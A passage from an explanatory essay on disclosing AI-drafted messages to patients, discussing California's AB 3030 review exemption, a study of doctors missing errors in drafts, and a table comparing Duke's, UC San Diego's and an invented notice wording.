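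The result shows that a licensed person can read a draft, miss a serious mistake and send it. That message would probably qualify for the exemption, since AB 3030 doesn't set a minimum time or standard for the review. The study can't establish how often this happens in practice, because it tested twenty doctors on invented patients. A doctor may be more careful with a patient she knows, or less careful at the end of a long day.

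A notice wouldn't correct the mistake either, but it would give the patient a reason to question a sentence that doesn't fit what her doctor said last week. Without the notice, she might blame her own memory. Clinics could also test their reviewers by planting errors in some drafts and blocking those messages from being sent, as airport scanners occasionally show security staff images of fake weapons.

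### The wording of a notice

UC San Diego Health adds a notice even though a clinician reviews its drafts. Duke asked patients which of five notices they preferred. The table compares these two with an invented one:

| Notice | What the patient can learn from it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duke: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" | Some software was involved | Could describe a spellchecker |
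| UC San Diego: "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor | Software wrote some of the text and a doctor checked it | False if the doctor changed nothing |
| Invented: "AI drafted this reply from your message and records. Dr. Tan read it and takes responsibility for it. To speak to someone, call this number." | Who did what, and whom to ask | Longer, and still no proof of a careful check |

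The Duke notice was the most popular of the five, ranked first by 33 percent of the 893 people who compared them. Cavalier and colleagues link its success to its brevity, and their health system adopted it. It may also have done well because it implies that the doctor wrote everything important. As with the bare apology in the driving experiment, the most popular wording may also be the one that reveals the least. A better test would ask patients afterwards who they think wrote the message.

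UC San Diego's wording is more exact, but the word "edited" needs the same care as the automatic consent statement in a scribe's notes. The portal can compare the draft with the message the doctor sent, so it can use "reviewed and edited" if she changed the draft and "reviewed" otherwise.

Patients may need more information than fits under a message. AARP's *Artificial intelligence usage by health care providers* recommends telling older adults in plain language what AI does in their care, who is accountable for the outcome, what happens to their data and whether they can opt out. A link or leaflet can cover most of this, as long as the notice itself mentions the use of AI and names a person to contact.

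Opting out is the hardest part to promise patients. In the Pew survey, 63 percent of respondents wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care. A doctor can easily write one patient's replies herself, but a hospital may be unable to exclude one scan from software that sorts all of them. In that case, the hospital should tell patients they can't opt out, because offering a choice it can't honour would itself mislead them.
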